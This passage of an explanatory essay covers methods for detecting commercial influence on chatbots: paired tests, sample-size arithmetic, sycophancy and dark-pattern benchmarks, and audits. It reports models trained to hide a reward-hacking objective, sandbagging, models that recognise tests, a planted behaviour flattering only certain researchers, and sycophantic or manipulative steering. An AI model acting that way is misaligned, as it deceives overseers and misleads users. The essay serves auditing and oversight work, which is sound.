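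5. Record which hotel the chatbot recommends, whether it leaves out a price or a cheaper rival, whether it discloses the commission, and how the conversation ends (with an answer, a question or a push to book).

Whoever scores the answers, whether a person or another model, should not know which version produced them.

The third step matters because models already favour some brands over others. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) varied whether a brand was real or fictional, the product's quality and its position in a list of ten. Over 14,395 trials with three models, real brands had an advantage, which was largest for products of medium quality. A paired test cancels out a fixed preference for a famous hotel chain. But a sponsor's message may work better for a chain the model already favours, so a test with only one partner could give a misleading figure for the others.

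The wording of users' requests also affects the results. Of the requests Maier and colleagues tested, asking for a table reduced sponsored recommendations the most, making them 47 times rarer on average across ten open-weight models. A company that tested only requests for tables would conclude that its sponsor instruction had almost no effect. Maier and colleagues also found it hard to reproduce a published rate from a paper's description alone, so the company should keep the exact prompts, settings and scoring instructions.

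### A test of commission in a travel agent

In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) ran a paired test on a simulated travel agent. A small open-weight model, whose prompt made it aware of commission, wrote messages recommending travel packages. Liu compared each message with a plain factual description of the same package. Another model played the traveller and rated how each text made the package seem, and a fixed rule turned those ratings into a decision to accept or refuse.

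The commission version raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points over 143 pairs, a net increase of 11 travellers. Liu used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the decision changed and checks whether changes in each direction were equally likely. The reported p-value of 0.003 is consistent with 12 changes towards acceptance and one towards refusal, since 13 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time.

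When a different model played the traveller, the net change was five. Even if all five changes went the same way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven 6.25% of the time, so the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. An extended run of 270 pairs produced eight changes towards acceptance and none towards refusal, which is significant (p = 0.008).

The 7.69-point figure is not an estimate for ordinary bookings, because Liu chose cases in which the traveller was close to changing their mind, and no real travellers took part. The two versions also differ in more than commission. One contains a written recommendation and the other only facts, so any enthusiastic message might have raised acceptance. Comparing the commission prompt with the set-up's third kind of prompt, which is aimed at the traveller's satisfaction, would probably isolate the effect of commission better.

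Liu also checked whether the models that wrote the messages complied with the task. One hedged or refused in 55.9% of its messages under the default prompt. If a model refuses more often in one version than in the other, the acceptance rate can change without any steering.

### Why it is not enough to check each answer

If two hotels suit a customer equally well, a reviewer will approve either recommendation. Suppose the chatbot recommends each hotel half the time without commission, but recommends the partner hotel 65% of the time with it. Every answer passes review, even though commission has changed 15 recommendations in every 100. The effect is visible only in the proportions, as it was in the Mount Sinai study of drug advertisements.

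An ordinary A/B test of sales would not reveal the problem either. As Liu points out, sales rise whether the chatbot has found customers a better match or talked them into a worse one that pays more commission. Checking individual answers is still useful for judging how much harm a shift does, because a move between two equally good hotels at the same price harms the customer very little.

### How many responses a test needs

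The usual approximation for comparing two groups gives

responses per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the commercial element. The number 7.85 sets the error rate at 5% and the power at 80%. This means that the test will raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and will detect a true difference of the assumed size 80% of the time.

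For a rise from 35% to 47.6%, as in the drug study, the bracketed term is 0.2275 + 0.2494 = 0.4769. The squared difference is 0.126² = 0.0159, so each group needs about 236 responses.

| Rate without the element | Rate with it | Responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 47.6% | 236 |
| 35% | 40% | about 1,470 |
| 35% | 37% | about 9,000 |
| 35% | 36% | about 36,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many responses. Even a difference of one percentage point can matter, because on a service that answers a million shopping questions a week it amounts to 10,000 changed recommendations.

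The same arithmetic applies when a test finds no difference. If a company collects 236 responses per group and finds a rate of 35% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +9 percentage points. The company can rule out an effect as large as the one in the drug study, but not an effect half as large.

### Repeated prompts and many comparisons

The formula assumes that each response is independent. Ten responses to one request are not, because they share whatever is peculiar to that request. If the two groups use different requests, the developer should multiply the sample size by

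1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of responses per request and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With ten responses per request and ρ at 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the 236 responses become about 660.

A paired test uses the same requests in both versions, which has the major advantage of removing the fixed differences between requests. But commission may change the answers to some requests a lot and others not at all. If the true effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average effect cannot fall below 20/√k points, where k is the number of requests. With 33 requests that is 3.5 points, or a 95% range of about seven points either way, however many responses the developer collects. Past a certain point, the developer therefore learns more from adding a new request than from running an old one again.

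Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer who tests five commercial elements on four outcomes makes 20 comparisons. If none of the elements has any effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 20 and require p below 0.0025 for each comparison. That raises the required sample sizes from 236 to about 450, and from 36,000 to about 68,000. The developer can keep the samples smaller by naming one or two main outcomes before the test and treating the others as leads to follow up.

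The travel audit covered 36 combinations of settings. To address both problems together, Liu compared the largest gap found with the largest gaps that chance would produce, treating each scenario, rather than each response, as a unit. The effect remained significant for both simulated travellers.

### Training with and without a commercial signal

When the incentive acts through training, the developer has to train two models. Both start from the same weights and use the same data, but only one receives the commercial signal, such as purchases or clicks. The developer then runs both on the same requests, with no advertisements or sponsor instructions in the input.

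Training runs differ by chance, so the number of models matters as well as the number of responses. With one model of each kind, even 36,000 responses per model can only establish that these two models differ, and the difference could be due to the random starting number used in training. With three commercially trained models and three others, chance alone would make all three of one kind flatter users more than all three of the other one time in ten. With four of each, the figure falls to about 3%. Few companies would pay for eight full training runs of a large model. They could repeat only the last stage of training, or use smaller models, though the result might not carry over to the product.

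Removing a signal also changes the total reward and its spread. The developer could instead train one set of models with the clicks shuffled at random among the answers. The clicks would keep the same average and spread but carry no information about which answers people liked.

Varying the weight on the signal gives stronger evidence. If flattery rises steadily as the weight goes from zero to half the planned value and then to the full value, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But an effect can also appear suddenly. In the earlier example of the poor business plan, the flattering answer scored higher only once the weight on approval passed 0.44, so a developer who stopped at 0.3 could miss it. The weight on the main signal also fell in that example as the weight on approval rose, so either change could have caused the effect. The developer can test the effect of approval alone by keeping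 the main weight constant.

These comparisons measure the effect of the signal but not the effect of the company's reason for using it. To separate the two, the developer would need to train a third set of models on ratings that people who are not customers gave to the same answers.

The model trained without the commercial signal may flatter people too. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even carefully filtered training data produced sycophancy. Any flattery that both models share needs another explanation. Testing the model after each stage of training can show whether it already flattered people before the commercial signal was added. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) runs three sycophancy tests in this way.

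### Leaving some users on the other version

If the incentive affects which finished version of the product is chosen, as in the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues' game, the test has to include that choice.

A company could keep two lines of releases, one chosen in the normal way and one chosen only on the quality of the answers, and assign a small random group of users to the second line for a year. Comparing the two models' answers to the same requests would show how the products have diverged. Comparing the two groups of users would show whether they now behave differently, for example by asking for more help with tasks they used to do themselves. The company could then give both groups the same version, as Google did in its long-term advertising tests, to isolate what the users have learned or become used to.

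Two lines are too few to rule out chance, however. In the earlier example of choosing the best of ten versions by return visits, flattery rose by an expected 2.3 standard deviations over five releases. A second line chosen at random from the same candidates would have no expected rise, but flattery in both lines would also vary by chance. By my calculation, the second line would end up more flattering than the first almost a quarter of the time. A difference between the lines would therefore justify examining the individual release decisions, but it would not prove that the metric caused the difference.

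Users who dislike a version may leave, and those who remain are no longer a random group, so the company has to count everyone it originally assigned to each version. If the second line falls behind in mathematics or speed, users may react to that instead of to the absence of commercial selection.

### Tests for manipulative design

A developer does not have to write every test request itself. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, compiled 660 prompts to test for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people against their own intentions, often for profit. The prompts cover six categories:

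- brand bias, or favouring the maker's own products
- user retention, defined as trying to create a sense of friendship
- sycophancy
- claims to be human or to have feelings
- harmful content
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

Kran and colleagues collected one response per prompt from each of 14 models. Three of those models also judged all the responses, and the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models' answers. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor to their benchmark, with prompts in Chinese and English and ten categories. One of the new categories is "asymmetry abuse", in which a model exploits a user's admitted ignorance, for example by recommending whatever benefits the developer or a third party. Asymmetry abuse appeared in 17.8% of responses.

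| | DarkBench | DarkBench+ (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 660 | 2,088 in the two languages |
| Models | 14, from 2024 or earlier | Nearly 40, mostly from 2025 |
| Average rate, all categories | 48% | 28.9% |
| User retention | 77% | 75.2% |
| Claims to be human | 35% | 2.1% |

The prompts, the categories and the panel of judges all changed between DarkBench and DarkBench+, so the fall from 48% to 28.9% does not measure progress. DarkBench+ also leaves out responses in which a model refused on safety grounds, which can make a cautious model look worse than it is. User retention is common in both, but it is defined so broadly that some of the responses may just be friendly. The differences between companies are more informative. In DarkBench, the four Claude models had the lowest averages, at 30% to 36%, while the four GPT models ranged from 48% to 61%.

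In both tests the prompts are designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rates do not apply to everyday conversations. DarkBench could not include companies' private system prompts, where a sponsor instruction would be. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking, notes that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people use. It compares those interfaces with the API, the direct connection that programmers use. A developer can test the full product, with its system prompt, memory and tools.

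Neither test includes a version without the incentive, so a high rate of user retention does not show that the company's revenue contributed to it. A developer could test this by running the prompts on both versions from a paired test. DarkBench averages 110 prompts per category. By the formula above, 110 responses per group are enough to reliably detect a rise from 30% to about 48%, but not a much smaller one. Using the same prompts for both versions would help somewhat, but detecting smaller effects would require more prompts.

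### Tests for sycophancy

Sycophancy tests measure several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses one test that checks whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, another that measures how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and a third that checks whether it protects the user's self-image too much. A model can pass one test and fail another, so a company worried about approval clicks should use more than one.

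The FIGS test lets the pressure develop over a conversation. A simulated user sends five messages and adapts to the model's replies. In one type of situation, the user is a team leader who wants help with a complaint about a colleague they believe missed a deadline deliberately. The model should keep responding that the missed deadline does not prove intent, however often the user insists, but it should revise its answer if the user produces a message in which the colleague admits doing it on purpose.

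Pulipaka and colleagues score sycophancy separately from how well the model acknowledges the user's feelings. The eight models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, but became cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. A test that scored only sycophancy would have recorded that as an improvement. This matters for commercial training because users also approve of kind responses. If a developer removes the approval signal and sycophancy falls, it should check whether the model has also stopped being kind.

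Some features of FIGS probably raise its failure rates. The researchers wrote two candidates for each of the 500 scenarios, and if a particular DeepSeek model failed only one, they kept that one. Also, one model plays the user and another judges the conversation. These features matter less in a paired test, where both versions of the product face the same scenarios and the same judge.

*SWAY* (2026) applies the paired approach to wording by varying the grammar of the user's statement and how strongly the user commits to a view. On one set of personal disputes, Claude Opus scored 0.505 for sycophancy when the user expressed a strong view as an imperative, and 0.003 when they expressed it as a question. The result of comparing two versions of a product could therefore depend heavily on how the test users phrase their messages.

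### A bias that helps the company without an incentive

A model that recommends its own maker's products looks like a clear case of commercial influence. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, and compared the rankings with benchmark results. Models from all three companies ranked their makers' products higher than the benchmarks justified, by 0.2 positions, and OpenAI's models did so most strongly.

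The bias benefits the companies, but revenue may not have caused it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) identifies another possible cause. In its experiments, models favoured whatever they identified as themselves, so a chatbot that has learned its own name may prefer products with that name, even if a charity made the chatbot. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to which product suits a task, so part of the 0.2 positions may not be bias.

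Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, examined how 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They checked whether each model treated stories about its maker more favourably than other companies' models did, because comparing different stories could mistake milder scandals for bias. They found strong evidence of favourable treatment for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none for Alibaba, Meta and Google. All seven companies have a commercial interest in their reputations, so that interest alone cannot explain the difference between them. Finke and Casper leave open whether the developers intended the bias, caused it by accident or did neither.

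The pattern also changes with the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the probability that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years, and mentioned a possible investment in one company. Three Claude models gave probabilities 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic. Two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google. OpenAI's models favoured their maker in product rankings and news stories but not in this forecast, which a single rule to protect the company would not easily explain.

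DarkBench's count of biased answers cannot show that anyone designed the bias, so its abstract overstates the evidence when it says that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". To look for the cause, a developer could first tell the same model that a competitor made it. If the model then favors the competitor's products, its idea of its own identity is the more likely explanation. If it still favors the developer's products, the developer should look at how training presented the company. Even then, the cause could be just a large number of the company's own web pages in the data.

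### Models that recognise a test

The vending-machine tests raised the question of whether models behave differently when they recognise a simulation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

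This measures what models can do when asked, not whether they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study which found that models that say they are being tested behave much the same as they otherwise would. But researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, so such behaviour is possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

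A paired test gives some protection because anything that affects both versions equally cancels out. It fails if recognising the test suppresses the behaviour being tested. Suppose commission raises a hotel's share of recommendations from 35% to 50% in real use, but has no effect when the model recognises a test, which happens 60% of the time. The measured rise is then only six percentage points, and the developer needs about 1,020 responses per group, instead of about 170, to detect it. The model may also recognise the test from the commercial element itself, for example if an invented sponsor with an odd name appears in only one version.

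Replaying real customers' requests, with their permission, makes a test harder for the model to recognise than using invented scenarios. The replies in those conversations should come from the model under test or a close relative. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by different models look test-like to different degrees, and that regenerating the last few messages did not remove the difference. The developer can also ask the model afterwards whether each conversation seemed real, and compare its answers for the versions with and without commission. If the model judged the commission version much less realistic, a small difference in its recommendations would be poor evidence that commission has little effect.

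## Finding the cause in training data, model internals and live use

A paired test works only if someone has chosen a behaviour to measure. The company in the hotel example knew to count recommendations of the partner hotel, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches before April 2025 measured flattery. A developer that doesn't yet know what to look for can search the data that will train the model, the model itself and the conversations people have with it.

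### What the reward data favours

Before a company trains a model on approval, clicks or renewals, it can learn something about the result by checking which features of past answers, such as length, predict those outcomes.

Simple comparisons can mislead because features of answers tend to occur together. Suppose users approve of 70% of accurate answers and 40% of inaccurate ones, whether or not the answer praises them. If 80% of answers with praise are accurate, but only 40% of answers without praise are, then users approve of 64% of the answers with praise and 52% of the rest. Praise appears to raise approval by 12 points even though it has no effect. This false effect disappears if the developer compares accurate answers only with accurate ones, and inaccurate answers only with inaccurate ones.

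Logistic regression makes this adjustment for several features at once. Suppose staff check the accuracy of several thousand rated answers, and the regression gives

score = −1.0 + 1.2 × accurate + 0.2 × length + 0.7 × praise + 0.4 × closing question

Length is in hundreds of words, and each of the other features is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The chance of a thumbs-up is 1 / (1 + e^−score).

| Answer | Words | Praise and closing question | Score | Chance of a thumbs-up |
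|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 200 | No | 0.6 | 65% |
| Inaccurate | 200 | No | −0.6 | 35% |
| Inaccurate | 400 | Yes | 0.9 | 71% |
| Accurate | 400 | Yes | 2.1 | 89% |

In this invented example, accuracy matters more than any other feature, but a long, flattering wrong answer still does better than a short right one. A model can add praise and a question to any answer, even when it can't find the right one, so training on these clicks would probably increase praise faster than accuracy.

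The regression does not prove that praise causes approval. Users who submit good work may receive more praise and also be in a better mood. If the staff miss some errors, the regression may overstate the effect of a feature that goes with accuracy, such as length. The developer can test whether praise causes approval by adding it to some answers, changing nothing else, and randomly choosing which users see each version. Renewals are harder to analyse than clicks because a subscriber may read hundreds of answers before deciding whether to renew.

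The developer can look for a commercial influence by fitting the same formula to customers' clicks and to non-customers' ratings. A feature that predicts the clicks but not the ratings is worth investigating.

This only works for features that someone has listed. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds features automatically. It starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each embedding from a few features out of a larger set. The method then describes each feature in plain words, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", and selects the features that predict which answer people preferred.

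The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. For instance, if the two answers in every pair are equally long, the data cannot show whether people prefer longer answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which takes the same approach to six datasets, puts the number at five to ten.

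Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while the raters behind two other datasets marked them down. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, safety improved by 37% and general performance did not fall. A company could correct its own data in the same way before training on it.

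The company would have to analyse its own customers' preferences first, because results from one group may not apply to another. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from a general chatbot arena did not favour polite answers, although the other datasets it examined did. If a grading model supplies some of the reward, the company should examine that model's preferences too. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find where the preferences of such models differ from people's.

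*DSPA* (2026) examined the internal features of a small Google model and found that those most connected with preference were largely markers of conversational style, such as tone and hedging. Praise and closing questions would also count as style, so a company that checked only the facts in its training data could overlook them.

Asking users what they value is not a substitute for this analysis. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people's stated priorities were, on average, almost unrelated to the text features the researchers chose to represent them, although requests about length did match how people rated length. Ratings are also noisy. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such noise mostly makes weak preferences harder to detect, and a larger sample helps.

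### Comparing a model before and after an update

Reward data can show what training will encourage, but the developer has to examine the model to find out what it learned. The simplest way is to give the old and new versions the same prompts and have another model list the differences between their answers. The developer should then check each difference on new prompts, because a long list will include some that arose by chance.

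A developer can also compare a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text, before and after fine-tuning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent used this comparison to infer the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompts alone. That training was narrow, however, and a commercial update may combine many changes.

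Developers can use persona vectors to look for a particular trait in a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. For sycophancy, the developer would use the description to produce some sycophantic answers and some candid ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract the candid average from the sycophantic one. The difference is the persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity.

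Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If sycophantic answers average (5, 2) and candid ones average (2, −2), the persona vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. A new answer with activations (4, 1) gets a score of

(4 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 3.2

The sycophantic average scores 4.6 and the candid average −0.4, so this answer is closer to the sycophantic group.

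The same score could help flag data before training. The developer would score each answer in the data and the current model's own answer to the same prompt. If the user-approved answers score higher on average than the model's, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. The developer could then inspect the highest-scoring answers and test the prediction by training a small model with and without them.

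A high score does not necessarily indicate sycophancy, because the sycophantic examples used to compute the vector may also have been warmer or longer than the candid ones. The developer also has to name a trait before computing its vector, and even a set of dozens of traits might not include something as specific as ChatGPT's teaser endings.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers test whether investigators can discover an unknown behaviour by planting one in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it pursued high reward in ways its developer would not have wanted, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without being told what the objective was, and three found it.

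This is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. In a different game, Taylor and colleagues made some models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and found that sending prompts and reading the answers was not enough to identify which ones.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the search as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They combined two training methods for planting each behaviour with two for teaching the model not to disclose it, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

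| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied prompts that make the model write the user's part | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internals gave the agent limited help in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

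The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which showed up in ordinary answers, through chat alone. Deferring to users who are wrong was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool. But with Petri it found another planted behaviour in 37 runs instead of 60, apparently because it relied too much on the tool.

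One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. When the agent had the model write the user's messages as well, the model wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A company could use this technique to look for models that manipulate only the few users who are susceptible, as the model Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users did.

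These models are artificial, which could make the search easier or harder than in a real product. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a behaviour instilled by deliberate, narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually from many influences. The agent also knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, whereas a developer might spend weeks investigating ten suspicions about a model with nothing wrong. But the researchers had trained their models to hide the behaviour. Nobody is likely to have trained a commercial chatbot to deny that it flatters people, so asking it directly or reading a few hundred ordinary conversations may sometimes be enough to reveal the flattery.

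### Monitoring real conversations

After release, a company can measure behaviour in real conversations without staff reading them. In a privacy-preserving analysis, software removes names and other identifying details, a model labels each conversation, and staff see only totals for groups large enough to hide any individual.

In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage Willison quotes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*.

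The 9% average would have hidden the rates for both of those subjects. But the classifier's mistakes affect every figure. Suppose it catches 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A measured rate of 9% would then mean a true rate of about 5%, and a measured rate of 38% would mean a true rate of about 44%. The error rates may also differ by subject, since a classifier could wrongly flag respect for someone's faith as unwillingness to push back.

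A company that monitors a model over time has to allow for changes in what people talk about. If Claude were sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations and 7% of the rest, and relationship conversations grew from a tenth of the total to a fifth, the overall rate would rise from 8.8% to 10.6% without any change in the model. The company should therefore compare conversations on the same subjects before and after each update. Even then, a rise would show that something had changed, but not that revenue was the cause.

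A company can sometimes trace a problem in live use to its cause by removing one possible cause at a time. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on X. A statement from the @grok account describes experiments that narrowed the cause to a few lines in Grok's instructions, including one to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to the statement, the lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

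This is unusually direct evidence from a deployed product that a planned instruction to be engaging can contribute to behaviour the company did not want, in this case offensive replies that were apparently unplanned. However, another line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and the statement does not separate the effects of the two instructions. It also gives no commercial reason for the instruction to be engaging, though X sells advertising.

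### Replaying conversations before release

A company can test a new model for unplanned behaviour without waiting for complaints. With users' permission, it can take real conversations, cut each one off just before an answer, and have the new model write that answer. Staff can then compare the old and new answers, using a sparse autoencoder to look for differences that nobody anticipated.

When researchers replay a conversation with a new model, only the first new answer is a true replay, because the user's next message was a response to the old model. Continuing the conversation requires a simulated user. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses another model to continue an existing agent session as the same person. In one kind of audit, researchers instruct this model only to observe, so that they can see what the agent does without pressure.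 This is closer to everyday use than tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, but the simulated user may still be more patient or consistent than the real one.

Finding rare behaviour requires many conversations. If a model tries to manipulate one user in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 independent replays for a 95% chance of including even one case. The company also has to recognise that case, which can be difficult because an answer that looks harmless in one conversation may be part of a pattern visible only across many.

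### Measures that look beyond the conversation

Replay cannot show what happened to the user afterwards. A company could ask some users a week later whether they still think the advice was good, whether they finished the task and whether they regret anything they bought. The delay gives users more time to find out if a confident, flattering answer was wrong.

Regret is hard to measure if users don't know that a better option existed. In the experiment with sponsored books, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by about five percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. A company could run a similar check by showing some customers the alternatives and any commission, and offering them a free exchange. The cost would limit such checks to small samples, but exchanges would be better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

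Complaints are easy to count, and a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate. But they don't reveal steering that users never notice, and they can fall as behaviour gets worse if the model becomes more flattering or dissatisfied users leave.

Measuring task completion can separate useful return visits from unproductive ones. If someone returns four times to fix the same formula, an engagement measure records four successes, while a completion measure records one task that took too long. But some conversations have no clear task, and a user who wrongly believes the model has booked a flight will report success, so the company should check that the booking exists where possible.

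### What outsiders can see of ChatGPT's advertisements

Outsiders have much less evidence to work with. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that most real audits are done without access to a platform's internal workings, so auditors struggle to build representative samples and can easily draw biased conclusions.

The audit of ChatGPT's advertisements by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa shows the value and limits of outside work. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, discusses who sees the advertisements. Brookings, an American think tank, published it in October. The audit used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate. That is fewer than three advertisements per 100 conversations,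 far below most rates that marketing firms reported for the summer. The date of the conversations and the choice of prompts could both contribute to the gap.

The 91 simulated accounts represented people from neighbourhoods with different incomes. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an advertisement fell by about 2%. At that rate, if an account from a $40,000 neighbourhood saw advertisements in 4% of conversations, one from a $90,000 neighbourhood would see them in about 1.5%. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but they warned that their sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

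The researchers could not tell why income mattered. OpenAI may not have targeted poorer users. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reports that, without personalisation, ChatGPT selects advertisements by conversation topic, general location and device type. Advertisers who bid more for certain places could produce an income pattern that nobody had specified, as could differences in what the simulated people talked about. OpenAI could check these explanations using its records of bids and of the advertisements that lost each auction.

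Outsiders also can't see the private conversations where an advertisement would do the most harm. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that in April OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default around medical, legal and financial advice, while keeping them out of conversations about personal and mental health. SE Ranking's count of advertisements on healthcare prompts covered only commercial questions, so it doesn't test whether OpenAI enforces that exclusion. Advertisers can't check either, because OpenAI gives them only totals such as views and clicks.

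The audit examined which advertisements ChatGPT showed and found them clearly separated from the answers. It did not establish whether advertising revenue had influenced the model that wrote those answers, because the records that could show this are internal to OpenAI.

### Who should be able to stop a release

Someone inside the company has to act on what these methods find. Suppose a new version would bring in $1 million but may have a flaw that would do $20 million of harm to users and the company. Releasing it is worthwhile only if the chance of the flaw is below 5%. A manager whose bonus reflects all of the gain but only a quarter of the harm would gain by releasing it whenever that chance is below 20%. Even an honest manager can accept too much risk, particularly when the gain appears in this quarter's figures and the harm takes a year to show.

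Product managers should still present the case for a release, because they know what users want and what a delay would cost. But the person who can block it should understand the behavioural evidence, not report to the head of product or sales, and have no bonus that depends on growth. Shares in the company would still give that person some interest in revenue, though much less than a quarterly target would.

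A person judged only by the number of incidents would have the opposite bias and might block almost everything. The company can reduce this problem by requiring a written reason and a review date for each block. Users can keep the old version during a block, so a delay of a week or two will usually do little harm unless that version has a serious fault.

This authority has to cover small changes, including system prompt edits, since a few lines were enough to cause Grok's offensive replies. It also has to cover concerns that staff cannot yet quantify, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. A chief executive may still need the power to overrule a block, but should have to do so in writing.
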